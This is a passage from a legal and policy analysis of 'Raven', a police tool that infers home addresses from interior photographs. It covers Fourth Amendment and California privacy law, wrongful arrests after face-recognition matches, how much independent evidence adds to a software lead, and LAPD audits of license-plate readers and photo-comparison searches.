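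Kerr had hoped for more guidance from the justices. Before they heard *Chatrie*, he suggested in a Volokh Conspiracy post, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"*, that the case could settle how warrants work for large databases. The justices left that question to the appeals court.

Ferguson's *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* puts more weight on what the software does. The paper is about AI that analyzes city camera footage in Real-Time Crime Centers, where police monitor many cameras at once. Officers can ask the software to find every white van or every man with an umbrella and trace them from camera to camera. The software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it learned from stored images. Ferguson calls this "an ongoing, active, two-part search process", unlike an officer watching a screen.

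Ferguson argues that older cases denying privacy in public do not settle whether video analytics is a search, because the technology does much more than observe. He argues that *Carpenter* and *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about GPS tracking, show that using these citywide systems is a search.

Only part of this applies easily to a single interior photograph. Raven presumably also relies on patterns learned or stored from other images, so running it is more than looking at a picture. But police cannot use one picture to follow someone through a city over time, and that ability is central to Ferguson's reliance on *Carpenter*. A critic of Raven does have an easier starting point, because the photograph shows the inside of a home, while Ferguson has to explain why people should have privacy in the street.

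To apply Kerr's test, a court would need to know what officers saw and what the database contained. Under Ferguson's argument, how the software found the match and how widely police use it would also matter. Kerr's test is probably easier for a court to apply to one photograph. Ferguson's concerns would become more pressing if a department ran every interior photograph it collected through Raven and kept the results.

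A judge can apply any such test only if they know that police used the tool. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's book on digital searches, describes a Louisiana detective who used face recognition to identify a man named Reid but told a judge only that the identification came from "a credible source". Police in Georgia arrested Reid, who spent six days in jail before they realized they had the wrong man.

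### Courts' caution about AI surveillance

Courts have mostly discussed AI surveillance in cases about license-plate readers. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of May 2026, shortly before the *Chatrie* decision, federal courts had generally rejected Fourth Amendment challenges to these systems. They usually reasoned that license plates are in plain view. But one district judge warned that linking the images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, might eventually become an unlawful search, and asked when that would happen. An appeals court reviewing footage from a pole camera worried that police could combine such cameras with face recognition or AI to learn much more about someone's life.

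These warnings give critics of Raven only limited support, because the judges were worried about collecting many observations of the same person, and one photograph produces at most one address. The warnings would be more relevant if police combined suggested addresses with plate-reader data and other records. A federal appeals court did find a violation in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, which the Congressional Research Service also discusses, but the program in that case was much larger than a search for one home, with police recording much of Baltimore from the air for 12 hours a day without a warrant.

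Investigators sometimes use a warrant to identify an anonymous person from a small clue. In a 2025 child exploitation case, federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. The Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal ruling on this kind of warrant. Police could use Raven for a similar purpose without involving a judge, because they would not need to demand customer records from anyone.

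### State law on obtaining electronic information

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which took effect on January 1, 2016, gives people additional protection when police, including the LAPD, obtain electronic information. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)*, state and local agencies may demand electronic communications or search a device only with a warrant, with consent or in an emergency.

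The original text, in Justia's *2015 California Code*, restricts when agencies can compel a service provider to hand over communications information and when they can access information on a device, either by handling the device or by connecting to it electronically. A California State Senate summary lists exceptions, including specific consent from the device's authorized possessor and a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An intended recipient can also give a message to the police voluntarily, so a witness could hand over a photograph without a warrant.

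These provisions control how police get a photograph, but they do not appear to restrict what police infer from one they obtained lawfully. The definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* include street addresses in the "subscriber information" that a customer gives a service provider, but Raven infers an address from what a picture shows, such as a sofa, rather than from an account record.

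CalECPA could still matter in a case involving Raven. A defendant can ask a court to suppress electronic information "obtained or retained" in violation of the act, according to FindLaw. The word "retained" could help a defendant if police kept photographs they should have deleted and ran them through the tool months later. The California Legislature's *SB 178* (2015), which created the act, needed a two-thirds vote because it would exclude evidence from criminal proceedings. With some exceptions, agencies that execute a warrant or obtain information in an emergency must also notify the targets they have identified, according to FindLaw.

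CalECPA does not bind the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. The Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act apply there as they do in Los Angeles, but any further protection would have to come from Florida law. The search clause in Florida's constitution may not offer more protection than the federal rules, so anyone challenging the use of Raven in Miami-Dade would need to check the clause and how courts have interpreted it before relying on it.

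## What a suggested address can justify

Entering a home is a search, and officers ordinarily need a warrant to do it, whether or not running a photograph through Raven is also a search. An address suggested by Raven gives officers a reason to investigate the home, but by itself it probably should not justify entering it.

Officers can investigate an address in several ways without a warrant or probable cause. They can look up who owns the property, search old case files for it, drive past, or knock and ask questions as any visitor might. Detectives would normally use these steps to find out whether a lead is any good.

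### Why a lead is not probable cause

To get a search warrant, an officer swears to a written statement of facts, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether those facts amount to probable cause. In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), a murder case in which face recognition led police to an apartment, the Ohio Court of Appeals listed the factors that matter to that decision, including how old the information is and whether anything connects the crime, the items police want and the place to be searched.

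Even a correct address from Raven would supply only part of this. It would show where someone took the photograph, but not when, or whether the person in the picture still lives there. A photograph of stolen jewelry on a bed might come from a vacation rental.

Investigators can fairly reply that leads are routinely imperfect. Witnesses misremember license plates, informants lie, and the tip about Joelis Jardines's marijuana was unverified. Detectives are supposed to check such information and take the results to a judge, and the warrant process is meant to catch weak cases. A critic can accept much of this. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column advising defense lawyers, Resch recommends treating software output like an informant's tip by asking what it rests on, how reliable it is and what independent evidence supports it.

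The investigators' argument works only if officers check the lead and tell the judge what they found. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly did neither. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face-recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

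That ruling came early in the case, does not bind courts in California or Florida, and concerned an arrest. But police also need probable cause to search a home, so it would be odd if a software result alone were too little to arrest someone but enough to search their house.

A tool with a measured success rate would make the question harder. Probable cause requires less evidence than a conviction, and a tool that found the right house for 60% of similar photographs might arguably establish probable cause about the location. No such figure is known for Raven, and a judge could not assume one.

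### How much a separate fact adds

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe Raven. Suppose a tool proposes one address for each of 100 photographs and is right 60 times. Officers then look for a separate fact, such as a delivery to the suspect at that address. Suppose they would find it at 90% of the right addresses and 10% of the wrong ones. They would then find it at 54 of the 60 right addresses and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 58 addresses with the fact, 54 are right, so finding it raises the chance from 60% to about 93%:

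0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

If an officer looks for the delivery record and doesn't find it, the chance that the address is right drops to 6 in 42, or about 14%, because 6 right addresses and 36 wrong ones lack such a record. The judge should hear about the failed search.

The result depends on how good the tool was to begin with, and on how rarely the fact turns up at wrong addresses:

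| What officers do (all figures invented) | Tool right beforehand | Result at right addresses | Result at wrong addresses | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a separate record | 60% | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Find the same record, with a worse tool | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Look at the photo again and see a resemblance | 60% | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Run the same photo again and get the same answer | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

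Checking a match by eye adds little, since the tool presumably suggests both right and wrong addresses because their rooms resemble the photograph. An officer who notices identical cabinets in the two kitchens may only be seeing the resemblance that produced a wrong match.

Face recognition has a similar problem. The ACLU and three other organizations filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of the defendant in the Ohio case. They pointed out that a larger database contains more strangers who look alike, and cited research in which people choosing a match from a list of software-generated candidates were wrong about half the time. People tend to trust a computer's ranking, which psychologists call automation bias. It is unclear how well officers would match rooms, but apartments that share a floor plan and a builder's standard kitchen seem likely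 to cause mistakes.

Independent support for a suggested address has to come from outside the original comparison. It could come from a witness who has visited the house, account records, or a sighting of the suspect at the front door. A second picture of the house might help if it showed a detail the tool had not used, such as a burn mark on the counter. The property listing that produced the match would not help, because the tool has already used it. The evidence also needs to distinguish this house from its neighbors, since evidence that the suspect lives in the same suburb would fit hundreds of wrong addresses.

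All this concerns only whether police have found the house in the photograph. If the photograph is several years old and there is a 50% chance that the suspect has since moved, a 93% chance that police have the right house means about a 47% chance that the suspect still lives there.

### A face match that led police to an apartment

The affidavit in the Ohio case illustrates these problems. On February 14, 2024, a gunman fatally shot a man on a Cleveland street. City cameras showed the gunman near 403 East 152nd Street before and after the shooting. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a nearby store. They sent images from the store's video to a regional police intelligence center, which used Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert as a likely match. Detectives said they then learned that Tolbert was on parole at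 Apartment 1 of 403 East 152nd Street.

Detective Michael Legg told a judge that police had "received an identification" from the "Fusion center". He did not mention face recognition, or the center's written warning that officers should treat results as leads and verify them independently. According to the ACLU, the face recognition search had returned at least eight photographs, showing more than one person. The judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

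The trial court excluded the evidence in January 2025, comparing the unnamed software to an anonymous informant. The appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2025 because the trial judge had not decided whether Legg made deliberately or recklessly false statements, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough to support the warrant. The trial court then excluded the evidence again, and the state had appealed a second time by April 2026.

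Prosecutors say the match was one part of a larger investigation that justified the warrant anyway, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Their case is reasonable because, without relying on Clearview, detectives had connected the man to the shooting by his appearance and had watched him go in and out of the front door.

But those observations point to a building, not to the apartment that police searched. In the paragraphs of the affidavit that the Ohio Court of Appeals quoted, Legg gave the apartment number as Tolbert's address only in the sentence about the match. A police report dated the day after the affidavit explained that the front door opened directly into Apartment 1. That detail would have been useful independent support if Legg had given it to the judge. The defense also argued that on the night of the shooting the cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving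 number 363, a different address on the same street, and that Legg left this out.

An officer with a suggested address could make similar mistakes. Evidence that fits every unit in an apartment block does not confirm the one the tool suggested, and a judge cannot consider other possible addresses without knowing about them.

### How the AI step can vanish from the official account

The Ohio defendant learned about the software in time to challenge the warrant, but Randal Quran Reid, who was arrested in Georgia on a Louisiana detective's word, went to jail without knowing why police suspected him. Officers stopped him as he drove to his mother's home the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, Fortune (2023) reported. They told him he was wanted in Jefferson Parish, and he remembered asking, "What is Jefferson Parish?" He had never been to Louisiana.

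The detective there, Andrew Bartholomew, was investigating the theft of expensive purses from a consignment shop. A Clearview match was the only basis for identifying Reid, according to Biometric Update. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* recounts that Bartholomew intentionally concealed the match from the judge by using the words "a credible source". Reid sued over the six days in jail and later received a $200,000 settlement.

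A judge who reads "a credible source" will probably assume the source is a person. If Bartholomew had named the software, the judge could have asked what other evidence connected Reid to the theft and learned that there was none.

Resch compares cases like this to "parallel construction", an older practice in which agents learn about a suspect from secret intelligence, then arrange an apparently routine traffic stop and begin the official account there. A detective can leave an AI lead out of the record in the same way, and with Raven could do so without writing anything false. The tool suggests an address, property records supply the owner's name, and the owner's driver's license photo resembles the suspect. The detective's report then begins with the property records. A defense lawyer might notice only that police had a picture of an unknown room on Monday and an address on Tuesday, with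 no interviews in between.

Even if the later facts are all true, how officers found a house affects how much those facts prove. Suppose the tool suggested 20 addresses, of which at most one was right, and officers checked each for a fact that appears at 10% of wrong addresses. They should expect to find it at about two of the wrong addresses. If they tell the judge about only one house and its matching fact, the match will look like much stronger evidence than it is, so the judge needs to know about the other 19.

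Warnings on software can also encourage secrecy. The disclaimer in the Ohio case included a sensible instruction to verify the result, but also instructions not to share the information outside the agency or use the results in "any court filing". A detective who followed these literally might well leave the software out of an affidavit. It would be better to tell officers to describe the result to the judge as an unverified lead. It is unclear whether Raven's terms include anything similar, and its contract would be the place to look.

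### Misleading omissions in warrant applications

The main legal remedy comes from *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 U.S. Supreme Court case. A defendant can challenge an affidavit by showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false material and decides whether the rest still establishes probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is void and the court excludes the evidence.

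Many courts apply a version of this rule to omissions. In the federal appeals court that covers California, a defendant must show that the officer left out facts deliberately or recklessly, that the omission tended to mislead, and that the affidavit would not have shown probable cause with those facts included. A Montana judge restated this test in *United States v. Howard*. Choosing to leave something out is not enough by itself, because officers cannot put everything they know into an affidavit.

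This test gives little protection against a hidden lead that turns out to be right. In the case of Bryan Kohberger, who later pleaded guilty to murdering four University of Idaho students, the defense objected that police had not told judges about their use of genetic genealogy, which identifies a suspect through relatives' DNA. The court upheld the warrants because the missing information "would have only bolstered probable cause" (Idaho courts, 2025). A prosecutor could likewise argue that, if the other evidence was sufficient, telling the judge that Raven also pointed to the house would not have weakened it.

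A defendant has a better chance if officers left out facts that count against the address, such as a blurry photograph or a different answer on a second run. Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida alleges omissions of this kind. Police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application omitted the poor quality of the image, a license-plate search suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county, and the fact that someone who lived in Fort Myers could hardly be a "regular" at that restaurant. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that a proposed new complaint adds contradictory face-recognition results to the list. The 93% in that headline describes the match, not the chance that police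 had the right man.

Courts do not always side with people whom police wrongly arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her near Detroit in 2023 over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A judge called the arrest "troubling" but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. An officer who never looks for contrary evidence may therefore be safer in court than one who finds it and omits it from a warrant request, which could discourage officers from checking.

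The Ohio judges also considered a different rule, which may suit Raven better. An officer may draw reasonable inferences in an affidavit but may not present a significant one as plain fact, because the judge must have a chance to test it. An inference is more significant if it bears directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. The test comes from a California appeals case, *People v. Caffott*, so a lawyer in Los Angeles could cite California authority for it. "The photograph was taken at 12 Oak Street" would be a hidden inference of this kind if the address came from Raven. The address is central to the warrant, and inferring it from a picture of a sofa is far from routine police interpretation.

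### Good faith, and searches of the wrong home

Prosecutors can generally use evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a judge's warrant, even if a court later decides that the judge should not have issued it. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984). The exception does not apply if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, or if the affidavit was so thin that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

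A defendant may therefore have to argue several points at once. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2025), Francis had argued that an agent recklessly failed to disclose a witness's conviction for falsifying evidence, that the affidavit was inadequate once corrected, and that the good-faith exception did not apply.

The exception gives officers who use Raven a good reason to be candid. If a detective tells the judge that software suggested the address and describes the checks, the evidence will probably still be admissible even if a higher court later rejects the warrant. If the detective conceals the software by citing only "a credible source", the exception is much less likely to apply. Candor won't be enough in every case, because as more judges rule that an unsupported AI result is not probable cause, officers will find it harder to argue that relying on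 one was reasonable.

Excluding evidence doesn't help a family whose home police searched by mistake, because there is no evidence against them to exclude. They would have to sue, as the family in the 2017 raid near Atlanta did. Suits over face recognition suggest that results might be uneven. Reid settled, Woodruff lost, and Osorio's case is continuing. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective after nearly six months in jail (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). She alleges that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

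Officers who enter a house without a warrant in an emergency still need a reasonable basis for believing that someone in that house is in danger. A photograph of an injured child shows that there is an emergency somewhere, but if the address is doubtful, the emergency may be at a different house.

### What the defense needs to know

Defendants can use these rules only if they learn that police used the tool. The ACLU cited a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases across 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face recognition.

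Prosecutors have a constitutional duty, known as the *Brady* rule, to disclose evidence that is favorable to the defense and material to the case. The rule might cover a Raven result that pointed to another house, or records showing that an officer who claimed to recognize a room had uploaded a picture of it. But Resch warns defense lawyers not to overstate the rule, since some courts treat it mainly as a protection at trial rather than a way to investigate a warrant before trial. Other disclosure rules may be more useful for that.

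A Maryland appeals court reversed a conviction because the state's late disclosure had deprived the defendant, Johnson, of a meaningful chance to challenge an AI-generated identification, according to the Public Justice Center, a legal advocacy group that filed a brief in the case. The state could not name the program police had used and had nothing further to hand over, so more time before trial would not have helped.

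For Raven, the defense would need the uploaded photograph, any cropping or enhancement, and every address the tool returned, along with any scores. It would also need the date of each run and the software version, since a later version might give a different answer. Resch recommends asking for such material early and asking specifically what the system does not keep. A general request for "all reports" will not produce a list of rejected addresses if nobody saved one.

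## How use can be checked afterwards

A defense lawyer can ask how police found one house, but checking whether officers use a tool properly across hundreds of cases requires an audit. No audit of Raven has come to light in either county. The nearest recent example is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers license-plate readers, another tool for finding people by location.

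### What the license-plate review counted

License-plate readers are cameras that photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and record the time and place. By July 2026 the LAPD had access to 298 readers on poles, seven on trailers, 140 on the roofs of police cars and about 1,500 inside police cars. The software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen, linked to a crime or connected with a missing person. A match sends an alert to the patrol car's computer.

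Reviewers took every alert from the in-car cameras, made by Axon, for August and September 2025 and removed the duplicates. Where a stop ended in an arrest, they also watched body-camera video and read the reports. The LAPD's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times in those two months. Officers received about 50,000 alerts through Axon's system, on 5,911 different plates.

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
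| Officers took no action, or entered nothing | 4,575 |
| Officers confirmed the plate but entered the wrong action | 1,182 |
| Police recovered a stolen vehicle | 337 |
| The plate matched, but the vehicle proved not to be stolen | 161 |
| A stop led to arrest (74 arrests in all) | 68 |
| Police found a stolen plate on another vehicle | 24 |

These numbers don't give a reliable error rate. Dividing the 161 by the sum of the 161 and the 337 recoveries gives 32%, but this leaves out the thousands of alerts with no recorded action. Dividing the 161 by all 5,911 plates gives less than 3%, but this counts all of those alerts as correct. The rows also add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap or count different things.

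Axon's system accepts only one outcome per alert and enters "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. The data therefore don't distinguish an officer who ignored an alert from one who acted on it but forgot to fill in the form. The roof cameras recorded no outcomes. The Inspector General acknowledged that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

Commander Randy Goddard of the LAPD called the readers "a proven public safety tool", according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). Recovering 337 vehicles is a real benefit, but the review had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many the police would have found without the readers.

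In the 161 cases, the camera read the plate correctly but the hot list was wrong or out of date. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the department's explanation that such cases generally come from record updates "outside of the Department's control", such as another police force failing to clear a plate. That is plausible, but LAPD staff add and remove the department's own stolen-vehicle entries, and the review did not break down the 161 cases by who made the entry. The article also reports that police "pulled over 161 innocent people", but the reviewers counted alerts and did not establish how many led to a stop.

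Raven could fail in a similar way by correctly identifying a house that the suspect left two years ago. An audit that checked only whether the software identified the house correctly would count that search as a success.

Detectives can search the stored plate records for leads in an existing case, which is closer than an alert to how they would use a photograph in Raven. The review has no figures on how those searches turned out.

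### Weak checks on officers' searches

LAPD policy requires the department to keep a record of each license plate search for five years, including the date and time, search terms, username and stated purpose. Detectives search using two applications, run by the vendors Flock Safety and Motorola. In both, they type the case details. In Flock's, they also type the reason in their own words and then pick an offense from a menu. In Motorola's, they pick a reason, such as "crime analysis". Officers describe similar cases differently, so an auditor can't easily sort the entries, and the Inspector General found that this made misuse much harder to spot.

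The department's technology bureau inspects the search terms every month, but it doesn't formally document the inspections or design them to catch misconduct. In July 2025 its staff looked for "immigration" and "ICE" (the federal immigration agency) and found neither. This is weak reassurance, because an officer who knew a search was forbidden could type a different term.

Policy also requires periodic audits by the LAPD's Audit Division, which had issued one report, in 2022. That audit found that inactive users still had open accounts, and the department now closes accounts after 90 days without use. The Inspector General recommended an annual audit and a clear warning that misuse can lead to discipline. On July 14, 2026, the Police Commission approved the review's findings and recommendations.

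Search logs can expose misuse if someone reviews them. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* describes an internal audit in Albany, Georgia, that led to the arrest of five former officers over plate searches allegedly unrelated to police work. In Dayton, Ohio, by contrast, the city could not determine how many of about 7,100 outside-agency searches with immigration-related reasons had returned a match. Those searches ran on a system that could include Dayton's cameras. A police commander had never fully implemented the safeguards that city commissioners approved in 2022.

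### Vendor agreements and free equipment

An officer's search log does not show what the vendor does with the data. That depends largely on the contract. LAPD detectives search Axon's plate data through Flock's application, but the department had no written agreement with either company about how Flock must protect that data. The Inspector General could not determine how much of this data Flock could access. A 2023 agreement covering Flock's own cameras let the company use the recordings for any purpose. California's State Auditor had told the LAPD in 2020 to add data safeguards to its plate-reader contracts.

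The LAPD had obtained better terms from Motorola. The contract bars the company from giving any license plate data to ICE, and from giving it to anyone else outside the department without written direction from a senior officer. The department can also audit the company's privacy and security program once a year.

In July 2026 the LAPD let its agreement with Flock lapse and began negotiating a new one. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, cited "serious concerns around civil liberties", according to *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Flock attributed the pause to "misconceptions". A new contract would give the department ownership of all the data and prevent Flock from sharing it or using it to train AI. A ban on training would matter at least as much for Raven, since its maker might otherwise use photographs of people's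 bedrooms to improve the product.

About a third of the LAPD's pole cameras were lent or donated. Flock lent 50 after the Palisades fire of January 2025, under a six-month agreement. The agreement did not cover data breaches caused by Flock, and the city attorney's signature line was blank. The cameras were still on loan almost 18 months later. The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a nonprofit that raises private money for the department, donated another 49 with funds from homeowners' associations. The Police Commission approved those donations in public, but private money may have influenced where police put these 49 cameras, which are all in West Los Angeles.

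The Inspector General recommended requiring the commission's approval for every agreement with a plate-reader vendor, including those that involve no money. Special Order No. 11 already requires the commission to vote on new technology, free or not. Under the recommendation, commissioners would also approve the vendor's terms, where the review found most of the gaps. The recommendation covers only plate readers, but the same reasoning would apply to a free Raven subscription.

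The Inspector General also wanted the LAPD to suspend new cameras and contracts until the public had commented and the city had reassessed its vendors. The Inspector General's *Public Listening Session* (2026) invited comments at an online meeting on July 30. By October the commission had approved a free trial of 30 Axon cameras on streetlights, according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). It is unclear whether the city had finished its reassessment by then.

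Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez tried to send the trial back to have safeguards added (*Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program*, 2026). The City Council voted 9–6 for a veto, one vote short of the ten needed (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026). A few weeks later, one council district turned down donated plate readers (LAist, *LAPD's plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock*, 2026).

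Checking a police department's purchases can miss software that its employees use for free. The Inspector General's *Review of the Department's Use of Photo Comparison Technology* (2022) found that the LAPD detectives who used Clearview AI had received free trials after attending a training course. Fifteen employees had accounts. Eight of them had run 18 searches for work, and the other seven didn't know their accounts existed. The day the department found out, it warned all employees that outside face-recognition software was prohibited. It also blocked the Clearview website on its computers. An auditor looking for use of Raven should therefore check the department's purchases and also ask Raven's maker for every account registered to a police email address.

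### What a log of photo searches would need

The same 2022 review is the closest model for a Raven log, because it covered searches in which officers submit a picture and get back possible matches. After each search of the county's mugshot system, LAPD detectives had to complete a short form recording the user, purpose, case number, date, result and whether the picture showed a victim, witness or suspect.

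Reviewers checked 83 searches from the second quarter of 2021. They found forms for 77, and all 77 contained every required entry. But the form had no entry for the source of the picture, so reviewers could not tell whether detectives had used a forbidden one, such as a body camera. They also could not verify the results. The most common favorable entry was that the search had "led to additional investigation", usually with no explanation of what happened next.

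By the department's count, 55% of the results that detectives entered in 2021 were positive. This figure measures how often detectives found a search useful, and some of those matches may have been wrong. The Inspector General found no procedure for tracking cases in which police stopped or arrested someone because of a false match.

The forms also showed why software should create part of the log automatically. LAPD inspectors compared them with a separate list of searches from the records division and found 30 searches with missing forms. Without the list, nobody would have noticed that they were missing. Two employees temporarily lost their access as a result of the finding. The case-tracking system also kept only one form per case, so each new form overwrote the last. If a detective had run ten photographs from one phone through Raven on such a system, only the last form would have remained.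 The department has since fixed the overwriting problem.

A useful log for a photo-location tool would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Name, serial number, date and time, all captured at login | Whether the user had training and permission |
| Case | A valid case number, and an offense chosen from a fixed menu | Whether the case exists, and whether use has spread to minor crimes |
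| Source of the photo | Who supplied it, when it dates from, and any warrant or consent | Whether police obtained and used it lawfully |
| Result | Every suggested address, or an entry that there was none | Whether officers tried several homes and reported only one |
| Checks made | Each fact officers looked for, including those they did not find | Whether the support was independent of the photo |
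| Outcome | Address right, wrong or never established, and any visit, search or arrest | How often the tool is wrong, and what happened to the residents |

The 2022 review recommended several of these for face recognition, including the date and source of the picture, the evidence that supported a match, and whether the search appeared in a warrant application. It is unclear whether the department adopted them.

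The log needs "never established" as a separate outcome, or it will have the same problem as the plate data. In a hypothetical case, officers run 200 photographs and later find that 60 addresses were right and 20 were wrong, but never learn about the other 120. The error rate is 25% among the addresses with a known outcome, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 70% across all 200. An auditor could narrow that range by investigating a random sample of the 120, but only if the log identifies them.

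The log would create its own privacy risk because it would contain pictures of home interiors alongside addresses, some belonging to people with no connection to the crime. A department could reduce this risk by restricting access to the pictures and setting a date for deleting them. A defendant or an auditor could not repeat the search if the pictures were deleted too early, so the date should probably depend on when the case ends.

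### Annual reports and public records

The LAPD's technology bureau presented its annual Comprehensive Technology Report to the Police Commission in June 2025. According to the Inspector General, the section on plate readers emphasized how often officers used them and their value in follow-up investigations. It also described the technology bureau and the Audit Division as responsible for checking compliance. A year later, the Inspector General's review found that the monthly checks were undocumented and that the Audit Division had produced only the 2022 report. An annual report by the department can show that a tool exists and roughly how much officers use it, but it is a poor substitute for an outside audit.

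It is unclear whether the 2025 report or any later one mentions Raven. If the LAPD was using the tool by then and the report omits it, the department should have to explain why.

San Diego requires more detail about outside access than Los Angeles does. San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2026) must state, for each technology, how often police shared its data outside the city, who received it, what kinds of data they received and under what legal standard. Los Angeles requires its report to cover use, effectiveness, compliance and cost. A San Diego-style entry for Raven might have to name the tool's maker as a recipient if officers upload photographs to the maker's servers.

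Outside audits are slower. The plate-reader review came out more than nine months after the period it covered, and officials discussed an audit of 2023 gang-unit stops in September 2026, according to LAist. A vendor could replace the model behind a photo-location tool several times in three years, leaving an auditor to assess a version that no longer exists. The Inspector General's *Audit Reports* list, which runs to September 1, 2026, includes no review of photo-location software. A police commissioner can ask for answers sooner. In March 2026, Commissioner Jeff Skobin requested a report on the LAPD's relationship with Flock after reading news coverage and talking to residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026).

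No comparable annual report is known for Miami-Dade, so a resident who wanted to know about Raven would probably have to request documents under Florida's public records law. The obvious documents to request are the contract, invoices, list of users, search log and any written policy. County staff handle large purchases for the sheriff, so it would make sense to send the request to the county as well. It is unclear which documents the law would let the sheriff withhold, what a request would cost or how long it would take.

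A successful public records request could reveal more than an annual summary does, because the contract would show what Raven's maker may do with uploaded photographs. But a request can produce only existing records. If the sheriff's office keeps no log of Raven searches, a resident might learn what the tool cost but have no way to find out how many homes deputies looked for.

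## What civil-liberties critics say and how police answer

After the October 2026 disclosure, TechRadar and The Nation published responses about whether police should need a warrant, who should approve the tool, and how far the law should protect pictures of the inside of a home. It is unclear what each outlet argued or whether the pieces were reporting or opinion. No reply from either police force or Raven's maker is known.

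Civil-liberties groups have taken positions on closely related issues, and police and other officials have responded to some of those positions, but none of these statements is about Raven.

### Calls for a warrant

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police had conducted a search by acquiring a suspect's phone location data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had joined a brief in the case, expected the ruling to have "broad implications" for data from other phone apps. EFF interprets the ruling to mean that people keep Fourth Amendment protection in that data even if they click "agree" to share it with a technology company.

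Brett Max Kaufman, a senior counsel quoted by the ACLU (2026), warned that "reverse searches" of data held by companies other than Google would still threaten privacy. In a reverse search, police start with a clue, such as a place and time, and look for unknown people who fit it. A Raven search starts similarly, with a picture of a room and no address.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected that judges decide too little before a geofence search. Often the judge finds only that a crime probably happened at a certain place and time, and police then track and identify people nearby without going back to court. The same objection could apply to a photo-location tool that suggested ten addresses for one room, since at least nine of the households would have nothing to do with the picture.

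The government lost in *Chatrie*, but none of the three groups' statements addresses officers who analyze a picture they already hold lawfully. The statements offer stronger support for requiring a warrant to obtain a photograph from a private account than for requiring a warrant to run it through the tool.

EPIC also urged policymakers to write their own privacy rules for location data. A legislature could similarly require police to get a warrant before using a photograph to locate a home, even if a court would not consider the analysis a search.

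### Pictures of the inside of a home

The ACLU's most relevant argument about photographs concerns cost. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, pointed out that nobody wants to pay officers to watch places where almost nothing happens, but software can do it cheaply. Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, cited the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that Google's Gemini model could analyze all 68,000 images in his photo library for $1.68.

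If studying a bedroom photograph takes hours, a detective will probably do it only in a serious case. If software made the work nearly free, a department could process every interior picture on every phone it seized. Raven's price is unknown and could be much higher than Gemini's, but the officer's time would still be a small part of the cost.

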